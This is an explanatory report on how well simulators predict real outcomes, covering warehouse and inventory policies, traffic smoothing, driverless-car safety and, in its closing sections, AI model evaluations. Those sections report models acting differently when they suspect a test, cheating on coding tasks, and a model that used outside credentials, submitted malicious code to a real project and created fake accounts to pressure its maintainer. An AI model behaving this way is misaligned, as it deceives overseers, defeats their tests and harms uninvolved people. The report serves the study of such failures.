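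The researchers trained simulated players on several hundred human games under various mixtures of these two rules, then used the simulated players to train a new rule. In games with 40 new groups of people, the new rule produced about 150 per cent more for the players than the best simple rule, and less inequality than the proportional rule. It usually stopped paying players who returned nothing, but only for a few rounds, and then made them a generous offer. The simulation had closely predicted the human results, including the total gains, the inequality and how long the pool lasted. This is good evidence that it can predict the level of outcomes as well as rank the rules, at least within this game.

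A harder test came when the researchers used what they had learned to write a simpler rule. It gives player i the share

e_i = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × c_i/Σc_j, where w = (R/200)²²

Here R is the size of the pool and c_i is what player i returned in the previous round. When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone gets an equal share. At 190 units w is about 0.32. At 180 it is about 0.10, so the shares are almost proportional to what the players returned. The simulation predicted that this rule would do about as well as the learned one, although the simulated players' training data included no games under it. In a new experiment with people, the total gains under the two rules did not differ significantly.

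These simulated players predicted people's behavior much better than the language models that play customers and patients do. One likely reason is that their training data showed how people responded to many different rules in this same game. The game is also simple, since a player only decides how much to return. The warehouse designers could collect similar data by trying several rules on the floor.

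Koster and colleagues then retrained their program on the new human data. The resulting rule produced higher total gains than the simple one, but people preferred the simple rule and thought it fairer and easier to understand. The researchers had trained the program to maximise only the players' total gains. The comparison was not quite fair, because they explained to players how the simple rule worked but told them only the aim of the learned one.

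People might also learn to get round a rule with practice, so the researchers had groups play three games in a row. Total gains rose from the first game to the third under the retrained rule and fell under the proportional one. Three games are still short compared with the life of a tax or benefit system. The simulation had predicted that the pool would last an average of 271 rounds under the original learned rule, but no human game ran nearly that long. The participants all came from Britain and the United States, and the researchers say that success in this game does not guarantee success in more complicated settings.

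### Replaying demand at Amazon

Developers may not need to simulate people if their policy does not affect what people do. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, used this idea at Amazon to train a policy that decides how much of each product to order every week. The result of an order depends on customers' demand, prices, costs and how long suppliers take to deliver. If the orders do not affect any of these, developers can replay a product's recorded history and calculate the stock and sales that a different policy would have produced.

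The recorded sales need one correction, because they leave out the demand that went unmet while a product was out of stock. Madeka and colleagues estimate this from visits to the product's web page:

demand = sales while in stock + C × page views while out of stock

where C is the average number of units sold per page view. If C is 0.05, then 200 page views while the product is out of stock add ten units to the estimated demand.

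When the replay condition holds and the records are complete, developers can test many policies on the same data with little risk of choosing one that was merely lucky. Suppose they test K policies on N products with independent histories for T weeks. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's average score in the replay is within

T(R_max − R_min)√[ln(2K/δ)/(2N)]

of its true average, where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in a week. With 80,000 products, 1,000 policies and 95 per cent confidence, this limit is about 0.8 per cent of the widest possible range of scores. Testing a million policies raises it only to about 1 per cent. The limit covers only chance, however, and does not allow for demand that changes in response to the orders.

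Madeka and colleagues tested their learned policy on 19 weeks of records not used in training. It earned 79.3 per cent of what a policy that knew the future would have earned, about a fifth more than a standard policy, which earned 65.5 per cent. Amazon then ran a 26-week trial on 10,000 products, assigning each at random to the learned policy or to its existing one. The learned policy reduced stock by about 12 per cent, give or take six points, with no detectable change in revenue.

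The trial supports the simulated ranking, since Amazon could hold less stock without a detectable loss of sales. It does not confirm the size of the simulated improvement, because Madeka and colleagues did not report the same score for the real trial. They also note that their simulator assumed suppliers would deliver every order in full. Real suppliers may fall short, and a policy that orders extra stock could then do better than the simulator predicts.

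*Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulator of this kind with two later deployments at Amazon. One was a year-long randomised trial of a learned ordering policy on about 20,000 products. The other ran a different policy on about 100,000 products for three months. The study tested forecasts of the total stock arriving at Amazon's warehouses, which Amazon needs to plan their capacity. It did not measure how much better these policies were than earlier ones.

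For the year-long trial, the researchers compared simulated and real values for each product and week. They fitted a straight line through zero, whose slope would be 1 if the simulated values were right on average. R² measures how closely the individual values follow the line and equals 1 for a perfect fit.

| Quantity | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.70–0.71 | 0.24 |
| Arrivals | 0.67 | 0.47 |
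| Stock | 0.90–0.91 | 0.81 |
| Sales | 0.99–1.00 | 0.92 |

Real orders were typically about 70 per cent of simulated ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that practical constraints may have changed the orders after the policy chose them, but they could not establish the cause. Sales depend largely on demand, and the simulator replays the real demand, so its excellent fit for sales is less impressive. A developer who checked only sales would have missed the large errors in orders.

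Despite these errors, the simulator was useful for forecasting. Wang and colleagues trained the same forecasting model twice, once on simulated results under the new policy and once on real results under earlier policies. The table shows each version's average error as a percentage of the stock that actually arrived.

| Weeks ahead | Year-long trial: simulated data | Year-long trial: older real data | Three-month deployment: simulated data | Three-month deployment: older real data |
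|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 12.7 | 25.6 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 14.8 | 15.3 | 27.8 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 15.2 | 9.4 | 28.1 |
| 4–10 | 14.8 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 25.2 |

The advantage of simulated data was small in the year-long trial, compared with the uncertainty of about three points in each figure, but large in the three-month deployment. A likely reason is that the new policy in that deployment differed more from the earlier ones, which made the older data a poor guide. This parallels Lucas's point about people, since a relationship measured under one ordering policy may not hold under another. Real results from the first weeks of a deployment could improve the forecasts further, and in the three-month deployment they reduced the error three weeks ahead from 9.4 to 6.9 per cent.

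The randomised trial also let the researchers check the replay condition. If orders affect neither demand nor prices, average demand and prices should differ only by chance between products under the new policy and those under the old. Prices and costs showed no difference beyond chance, but demand and suppliers' delivery times showed small differences that chance would not explain. Orders could plausibly have caused these, since suppliers see the orders and customers see whether a product is in stock, though the study does not identify a cause. The replay condition therefore holds only approximately, even in a business that seems well suited to it.

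The simulated results matched reality better for products that had used the new policy than for those that had stayed on the old one. Part of this difference was inevitable, because for products on the old policy the researchers compared simulated results under the new policy with real results under the old one. The difference is therefore weak evidence about the simulator's errors.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

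Replay is harder to justify on a motorway, where other drivers can react to what a controlled car does. In heavy traffic, one driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels back along the road, wasting fuel. A car that leaves a larger gap and keeps a steadier speed can absorb part of a wave and smooth the traffic behind it. CIRCLES, a project run by several American universities with carmakers, aimed to improve the energy efficiency of motorway traffic by at least 10 per cent in this way, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025).

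Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained speed controllers on recordings of real drives along Interstate 24 in Tennessee. The simulator replays a recorded car's movements at the head of a single lane, with controlled cars and simulated human-driven cars behind it. This is reasonable because drivers respond mainly to the traffic ahead, but drivers in other lanes may cut into the gap in front of a controlled car. The controllers still worked when Lichtlé and colleagues added lane changes to the simulation. With 4 per cent of the cars controlled, the controllers saved more than 15 per cent of the fuel on recordings with many traffic waves.

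From 14 to 18 November 2022, the project tested 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues on Interstate 24 near Nashville, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) calls it the largest test of traffic-smoothing automated vehicles up to 2023. Almost 300 roadside cameras tracked the traffic. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports estimated energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars.

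This is close to the simulated figure, but that figure covers a line of traffic with one car in 25 under control, on recordings with many waves, whereas the road estimate covers traffic near the controlled cars. Their agreement is only weak evidence that the simulator was accurate. The fleet also used several control methods, so the road estimate does not isolate the effect of the learned controllers.

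The motorway carried so much traffic that any effect was hard to detect. The cameras record more than 150,000 vehicles a day, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). Even if each of the 100 cars had passed them ten times a day, the fleet would have made up less than 1 per cent of the traffic. The researchers therefore had to look for savings close to the controlled cars. But the drivers near them may have differed from the rest, for instance if impatient drivers overtook and left calmer ones behind.

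Researchers could not repeat the same morning without the 100 cars to measure their effect. Traffic changes from day to day with the weather, accidents and the number of people travelling, and five days allow few comparisons. An earlier experiment on a closed circular track largely avoided this problem. Researchers let about 20 drivers form traffic waves, then switched on the control in one car and watched the waves fade.

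The cameras recorded how vehicles moved but not how much fuel they burned, so the researchers calculated fuel use with energy models. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* says that the estimated savings depend heavily on the accuracy of these models. If a model overstated all fuel use by 10 per cent, the percentage saving would be unchanged. If it overstated only the fuel used in accelerating, smoother traffic would appear to save more fuel than it did.

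A longer trial could keep the same 100 cars on the road and choose at random each morning whether to switch the controllers on. Over several months, good and bad traffic would tend to balance out between the days with the controllers on and the days with them off. Regular commuters would also have time to learn which cars leave a gap, and might start cutting in front of them more often.

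## Driverless cars: simulated tests and the record on the road

The Interstate 24 researchers were trying to measure fuel use, and every trip uses fuel. A safety claim for a driverless car concerns deaths and serious injuries, which are so rare that a fleet can drive for years before enough occur to estimate their rate.

### How many miles without a death

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety on the road. They took as their standard the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a death rate of λ per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance that it drives m miles without one is

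P(no deaths) = e^(−λm)

To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet's rate is below the human one, its owner needs a clean record so long that a fleet with the human rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of achieving it. That requires

m = ln(20)/λ = 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance if no deaths occurred. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths would raise it to about 578 million.

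A safe fleet can easily fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74 per cent chance. Measuring a death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than showing that it is below a limit, requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

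One company, Alphabet's driverless taxi firm Waymo, has now driven the shortest of these distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. In October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the total above 300 million, according to a Chinese business news report, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Tesla announced 10 million miles in December, though Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that some of these may have had a human supervisor. Even a fleet with the average human death rate would have about a 90 per cent chance of covering 10 million miles without a death.

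Waymo's total does not complete the proof, partly because its published crash table combines deaths with serious injuries, and a single death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles. The fleet also drove those miles with many versions of the software. In October 2025 it was driving about two million miles a week, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo issued one driverless software release on 20 August that year and another on 5 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 22 million miles between the two releases, 8 per cent of the distance needed. Miles driven with earlier versions are still evidence if the software changed little, but a small change can introduce a new fault, as one of these two releases did.

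### Why simulated miles cannot be added

A simulator could supply the missing miles quickly, but the formula allows only for chance. It assumes that every mile carries the risks of the road. Suppose the real death rate has two parts:

λ_real = λ_modelled + λ_missing

The car's death rate has two parts, the first from causes the simulator includes and the second from causes it leaves out. Even an unlimited number of simulated miles without a death would put an upper limit on only the first part, and only if the simulator models those causes correctly. The second part could still be as high as the human death rate. A few paired real runs could not correct for the second part, so without other evidence the owner would still need 275 million real miles.

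Simulated miles are also deliberately unlike ordinary ones. Developers have little use for an hour of empty road, so they fill the simulator with hazards. To turn the results into a rate per mile, they have to know how often each hazard occurs:

crashes per mile = Σ f_k × p_k

Here f_k is how often situation k arises per mile and p_k is the chance that the car crashes when it does. As an invented example, suppose a truck drops its load in front of the car once in 10 million miles, and the car hits the load in 2 per cent of simulated runs. This situation then adds one crash per 500 million miles.

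This division of labour makes good use of simulation. A car would have to drive 10 million miles on average to meet one falling load. If the simulator is accurate, ten thousand simulated runs would measure the crash probability to within about 0.3 percentage points. Road records supply the frequencies, and tests on a track can check some of the probabilities. But the sum covers only the situations on the list. It also assumes that the frequencies stay the same once driverless cars are on the road, and they may change where people react to the cars, as the warehouse workers did to the robot.

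### From simulated cars to real ones

Developers usually replace the simulated parts of a test with real ones in stages, several of which Lambertenghi and colleagues describe. In *software-in-the-loop* testing, the driving software runs in a simulated environment. In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, engineers connect real equipment, such as the car's control computer, to simulated inputs, which can reveal that the equipment responds too slowly. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a real car responds to traffic that is partly or wholly simulated. Developers also test on closed tracks and then on public roads, normally starting with a person ready to take over.

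Adding a real part to a simulated test makes the test more informative only about what depends on that part. If a real car brakes on an empty track for a virtual pedestrian, the test covers its brakes and tyres but not whether its cameras can pick out a person at dusk. Recordings of real drives contain real camera images, but the other drivers in them cannot react to the new software. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore record separately whether the road, the other road users, the sensing, the car's estimate of its position, its steering and brakes, and its computer are real or simulated. They warn that a label such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" does not show which of these are real.

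Simulated testing is changing quickly. In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive environments. Waymo's model generates both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Waymo needs both because it maintains that cameras alone are not enough for a driverless car (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Engineers can change a scene by describing it in words, altering the road layout or making the car take a different action. Waymo's example scenes included a tornado and an elephant in the road.

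Such a model can produce situations that the fleet has never recorded, which a simulator limited to replaying old drives cannot. It therefore helps people list hazards, though somebody still has to think of each one and ask for it. It does not show how often those hazards occur. Even if a simulated elephant looks real, that is weak evidence that it moves like a real one, and the chance of a crash depends on how it moves.

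Research on the reality gap helps developers with this less than its volume suggests. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 76 per cent tried to reduce the gap. Among the 103 that did so without also measuring it, 45 compared simulated results directly with real ones or with matched cases, and 15 made no substantive evaluation. Researchers also studied camera perception (56 studies) more often than the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users (12).

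Only 61 studies used measures from more than one of four families (sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). The rest could show, for example, that simulated images had become more like photographs without checking whether the car braked in the same cases as on the road. Even the 61 do not necessarily show that a difference in one family, such as sensing, caused a difference in another, such as driving behaviour. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that measuring several families does not establish which discrepancies change whether a car passes a test, and they call for research on that question. Until developers know this, a team that improves its simulated images cannot tell whether it has made false confidence less likely.

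### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel drove past a stopped bus in Georgia. The agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, given how far the fleet had driven. By 24 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 such violations. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked whether the company would stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles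 Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the cause in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An existing feature keeps the cars from obstructing public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles. It had not caused this behaviour until the release of 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to get out of the way.

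The first known case came on 22 September, about a week after Waymo had put the release into wide use. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. They wrote a correction, which Waymo installed in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November "following successful validation". The filing does not describe that validation or how Waymo had tested the August release, so the case is no evidence that the faulty software or the correction had passed tests in a simulator.

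The filing lists 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is very roughly one citation for every 1.4 million miles, so a road test of 100,000 miles would have had only about a 7 per cent chance of including one. But most of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus, so the fault must have been far more common per encounter. A track or simulator test that repeatedly placed the car in front of a stopped bus might have found it quickly, though a simulator's virtual bus would have had to mislead the prediction software in the same way as a real one. Unlike the warehouse failure, this fault could be found without new knowledge of how people behave, because it lay in how two parts of Waymo's own software worked together.

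The correction did not end the violations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district told NHTSA about five more in November, after Waymo had announced software updates. Some of those cars might not yet have received the final correction, but that cannot explain an incident on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

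On that morning, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students in Austin. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car, and nobody crashed. These findings are preliminary, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

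In this failure, the car requested help from a remote assistant and got a wrong answer, whereas in the one in the recall filing it decided that it was in the way. A test of the driving software that automatically supplied the right answer could not have revealed the problem. To find it in advance, testers would have had to include the remote assistants and give them the same camera views and time to answer that they have on the job.

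On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall's correction was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. NHTSA had identified a large number of incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the correction. NHTSA's statement shows that the violations continued, but not that the correction had no effect. The period after the correction was probably much longer than the eight weeks before it, so most of the incidents could fall in that period even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply.

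Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Later changes may have worked, but the number of citations also depends on whether violations are recorded. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. In a city without such cameras, a fleet could break the rule just as often and receive far fewer citations.

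### What the crash record shows

None of the violations in the recall filing led to a collision. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Five human drivers passing one bus are much too few to test that claim. The evidence on crashes in general is far more extensive and strongly favours Waymo.

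The table gives Waymo's figures for its 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving serious injury or death, and Waymo's cars had about three. Waymo's cars also had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Comparing rates of these crashes takes much less driving than comparing rates of deaths alone. By the earlier formula, a fleet could show that it has serious crashes less often than human drivers do by driving about 14 million miles without one. For crashes with any injury, it would need only about 800,000 miles.

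The human figures come from police records for the same areas, excluding motorways, and Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police. That adjustment is uncertain, but without it Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate.

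Other differences are harder to remove. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because it lacks records of how far people drive at each hour. None of the cities in its comparison gets much snow. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, and a crash cannot injure anyone inside an empty car. The airbag figures are a partial check on this, since the other vehicle's airbags can go off whether or not Waymo's car is empty.

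The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, made its own comparison using data from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, which is very close to Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent. In Austin, the rate of police-reportable crashes was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

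Both results rely on crash reports that Waymo had to submit to NHTSA and on mileage that it chose to publish, so they are not fully independent. The institute did, however, decide for itself which crashes to count. It found that only 22 per cent of the 736 public-road crashes that all companies reported as happening with the automation engaged were serious enough that a person would have reported them to the police. It could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's rivals because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

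Waymo has reduced some kinds of crash much more than others. The institute's study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. A car has much less control over being hit from behind, because that depends on how other drivers react to its braking, which is also one of the harder things to simulate.

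This is good evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile than the average driver would have on the same kinds of road. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes may not fall in the same proportion as crashes with injuries. It is also of little use for judging Waymo's simulator. Testing the simulator would require comparing the crash rates predicted before each release with the actual rates afterwards, and Waymo's crash tables contain only the actual rates.

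A good overall record can also hide a specific fault. If Waymo's cars injured one child every 100 million miles by passing school buses, the company's injury rate would rise from about 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, too small a change to detect in the total. Investigators found the problem by looking specifically at school buses. Still, the violations do not cancel out the hundreds of injury crashes that the comparison suggests the fleet has avoided. A regulator needs the overall rate to decide whether the cars should be on the road, and the specific cases to decide what Waymo has to fix.

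### The United Nations rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Major car markets, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, support the rules. They require a manufacturer to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent human.

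The manufacturer has to make this argument in a *safety case*, a structured document that sets out the safety claims and the evidence for them. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the global version of the rules, requires evidence from virtual tests, track tests and real roads. Manufacturers also need an audited system for managing safety throughout the life of the vehicle. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, so a manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible before relying on the results. Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer has to monitor their performance continuously and report on it, and each car has to store data relevant to safety.

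Authorities can also check a manufacturer's evidence through physical tests. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers *confirmatory testing* as part of deciding whether a vehicle complies. But according to the forum's records, the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with a pass mark. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to pass by tuning its software to a short list of known tests, but much then depends on how well an authority can judge a long technical argument by a company that knows its own simulator far better.

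Confirmatory tests can reveal that a simulator is unreliable, but they cannot establish that it is reliable for rare events. Suppose an authority picks 30 situations at random from the manufacturer's simulated tests, repeats them on a track and gets the same verdict every time. It could then be 95 per cent confident only that the track and the simulator disagree in fewer than about 9.5 per cent of such situations. That would support the simulator's verdicts on ordinary events, but claims about deaths concern much smaller probabilities. The sample would also leave out every situation that the manufacturer had not thought to simulate.

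Judging driverless cars against a competent human driver increases the need for simulation. Waymo compares its cars' road record with that of all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, so beating that average does not show that the cars match a competent driver. For its tests of collision avoidance, Waymo uses a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already watching the developing conflict. It cannot easily make the same comparison with road data because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The test result therefore also depends on the accuracy of the driver model. If the modelled driver reacts too slowly, the driverless car will look better than it should.

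The rules do not treat simulation as sufficient evidence, but they assume that a simulator that has matched reality in some situations will also be accurate in similar, unchecked ones. Experience with robots supports this assumption for small changes to familiar tasks. The rules rely on the manufacturer to judge which situations are similar. The August 2025 release suggests how hard it can be to tell whether a change is small, since new predictions of other road users' behaviour altered what the car did at school buses through an existing feature.

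Monitoring cars in service is meant to catch faults that the other tests miss, so the public bears the risk of each fault until someone corrects it. This is easier to justify for common, minor faults than for one whose first sign could be a child's death. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known school-bus case to install its correction throughout the fleet, and NHTSA was still asking a year later whether the correction had worked. Engineers also have to test a correction before releasing it. If they test it only in a simulator that failed to show the fault, they must first make the simulator reproduce the recorded failures. Even then, the simulator may not include the cause of the next failure, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant in Michigan.

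## AI models whose conduct is tested in artificial situations

Unlike the software in a driverless car, a large language model might act differently because it has worked out that a situation is simulated. It has learned from text that includes writing about AI tests, and it can sometimes tell from a tidy plot or an implausible reply that someone has staged the situation. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. If the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, even a test that copies every detail of its real work could mislead its developers.

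Developers therefore need to know whether the model notices, whether noticing changes what it does, and whether the scenario resembles real use. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share q_test of its test runs and a share q_real of its real uses. It misbehaves at a rate b_s when it suspects a test and b_u when it does not. Then

real rate − test rate = (q_test − q_real) × (b_u − b_s)

In an invented example, a model might suspect that it is being tested in 90 per cent of test runs and 1 per cent of real uses, and misbehave 5 per cent of the time when suspicious and 30 per cent otherwise. It would then misbehave in 7.5 per cent of test runs but nearly 30 per cent of real uses. If suspicion did not affect its conduct, the two rates would be equal however often it suspected a test. The formula assumes that b_s and b_u are the same in the test as in real use, which they may not be if the scenario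 is unlike anything people ask the model to do.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, released its newest models on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic also published a *system card*, a long report on the model's tests.

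In some of these tests, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's account of the system card. The rate for Mythos 5, released in June, was 39 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 had already reached 3.3 per cent in September, so most of the improvement came before Mythos 5.2.

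Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version before release, the model considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in 96 per cent of cases. Only the remaining 4 per cent showed what it does when it doesn't raise the possibility. Even then, it may have suspected a test without saying so, since Anthropic had reported of Mythos 5 that such awareness is "not always verbalized".

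Anthropic therefore also has an investigator examine the model's internal activity during a test, and a judge score how far awareness of the test shaped what the model did. cheema (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. For Mythos 5.2, awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for the earlier Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot tell how much to correct the other results.

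A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), published two days after the release, describes giving Fable 5.2 a programming task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent.

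Across a set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task that had exploitable flaws and wasn't built as a trap. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison with and without the added line covers only one task. The line may also have reminded the model to behave, which is different from the model noticing for itself. Still, a developer who relied only on the traps could easily have concluded that Fable 5.2 was much more honest than it was.

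### The incident of July 2026

UK AISI tests whether AI models could help with cyberattacks. In one test in July 2026, models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave them real internet access, so that they had the tools a human attacker would have, and switched off some of the usual safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these, out of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

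In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the exercise, and made fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. The test was partly to blame. Cyber Daily reports AISI's view that a configuration error left some tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches.

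Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI said it did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If the model had made an honest mistake, clearer information would have prevented the attack.

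Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation for AISI by replaying the run. They started from the model's summary of its work when it was about to submit the code, and added up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. The model then continued, while a simulator with no internet access generated the replies to its actions. In a separate branch of the replay, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

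With about four statements added to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet even with all 16 statements added, it continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. It usually stopped only when the summary also contained an explicit order not to attack, and it still continued in three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar mismatch between words and conduct in six of the seven models they compared, though for some models it depended on how the question was phrased. A developer therefore learns rather little by asking a model what it will do on a long task.

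The replays also cast doubt on the formula's assumption that the model first forms a belief and then acts on it. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for doubting it. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. The researchers listed 15 such faulty arguments, all favouring the conclusion that the target was simulated. They think the model used "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task.

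Anthropic found the same tendency in a separate incident, where Mythos 5 had been told it had no internet access but did. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic describes showing fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from that run separately. The copies were much more likely than the original to read the evidence as a sign of a real system. If a model reasons this way, making a test more realistic may not change what it believes, or claims to believe.

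The replays have two weaknesses as evidence. First, they start after the model has settled on its plan, so they measure whether it stops, and a model might respond better to the same information at the outset. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that recognising harm early did reduce attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. Second, the replays were simulations, so a model that called the maintainer simulated in them was correct. On their own, they could not rule out the defence that Mythos 5 knew nobody could get hurt. The July run involved a real maintainer, which makes that defence much harder to believe.

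### Better behaviour or better guessing

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which they could attack an outsider. Anthropic had separately built a simulated version of its own Mythos 5 incident. The table shows how often three Claude models tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's challenges, and how often they acted in seriously harmful ways in Anthropic's simulation.

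| Model | AISI's challenges (%) | Anthropic's replication (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | about 80 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | about 30 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | about 30 |

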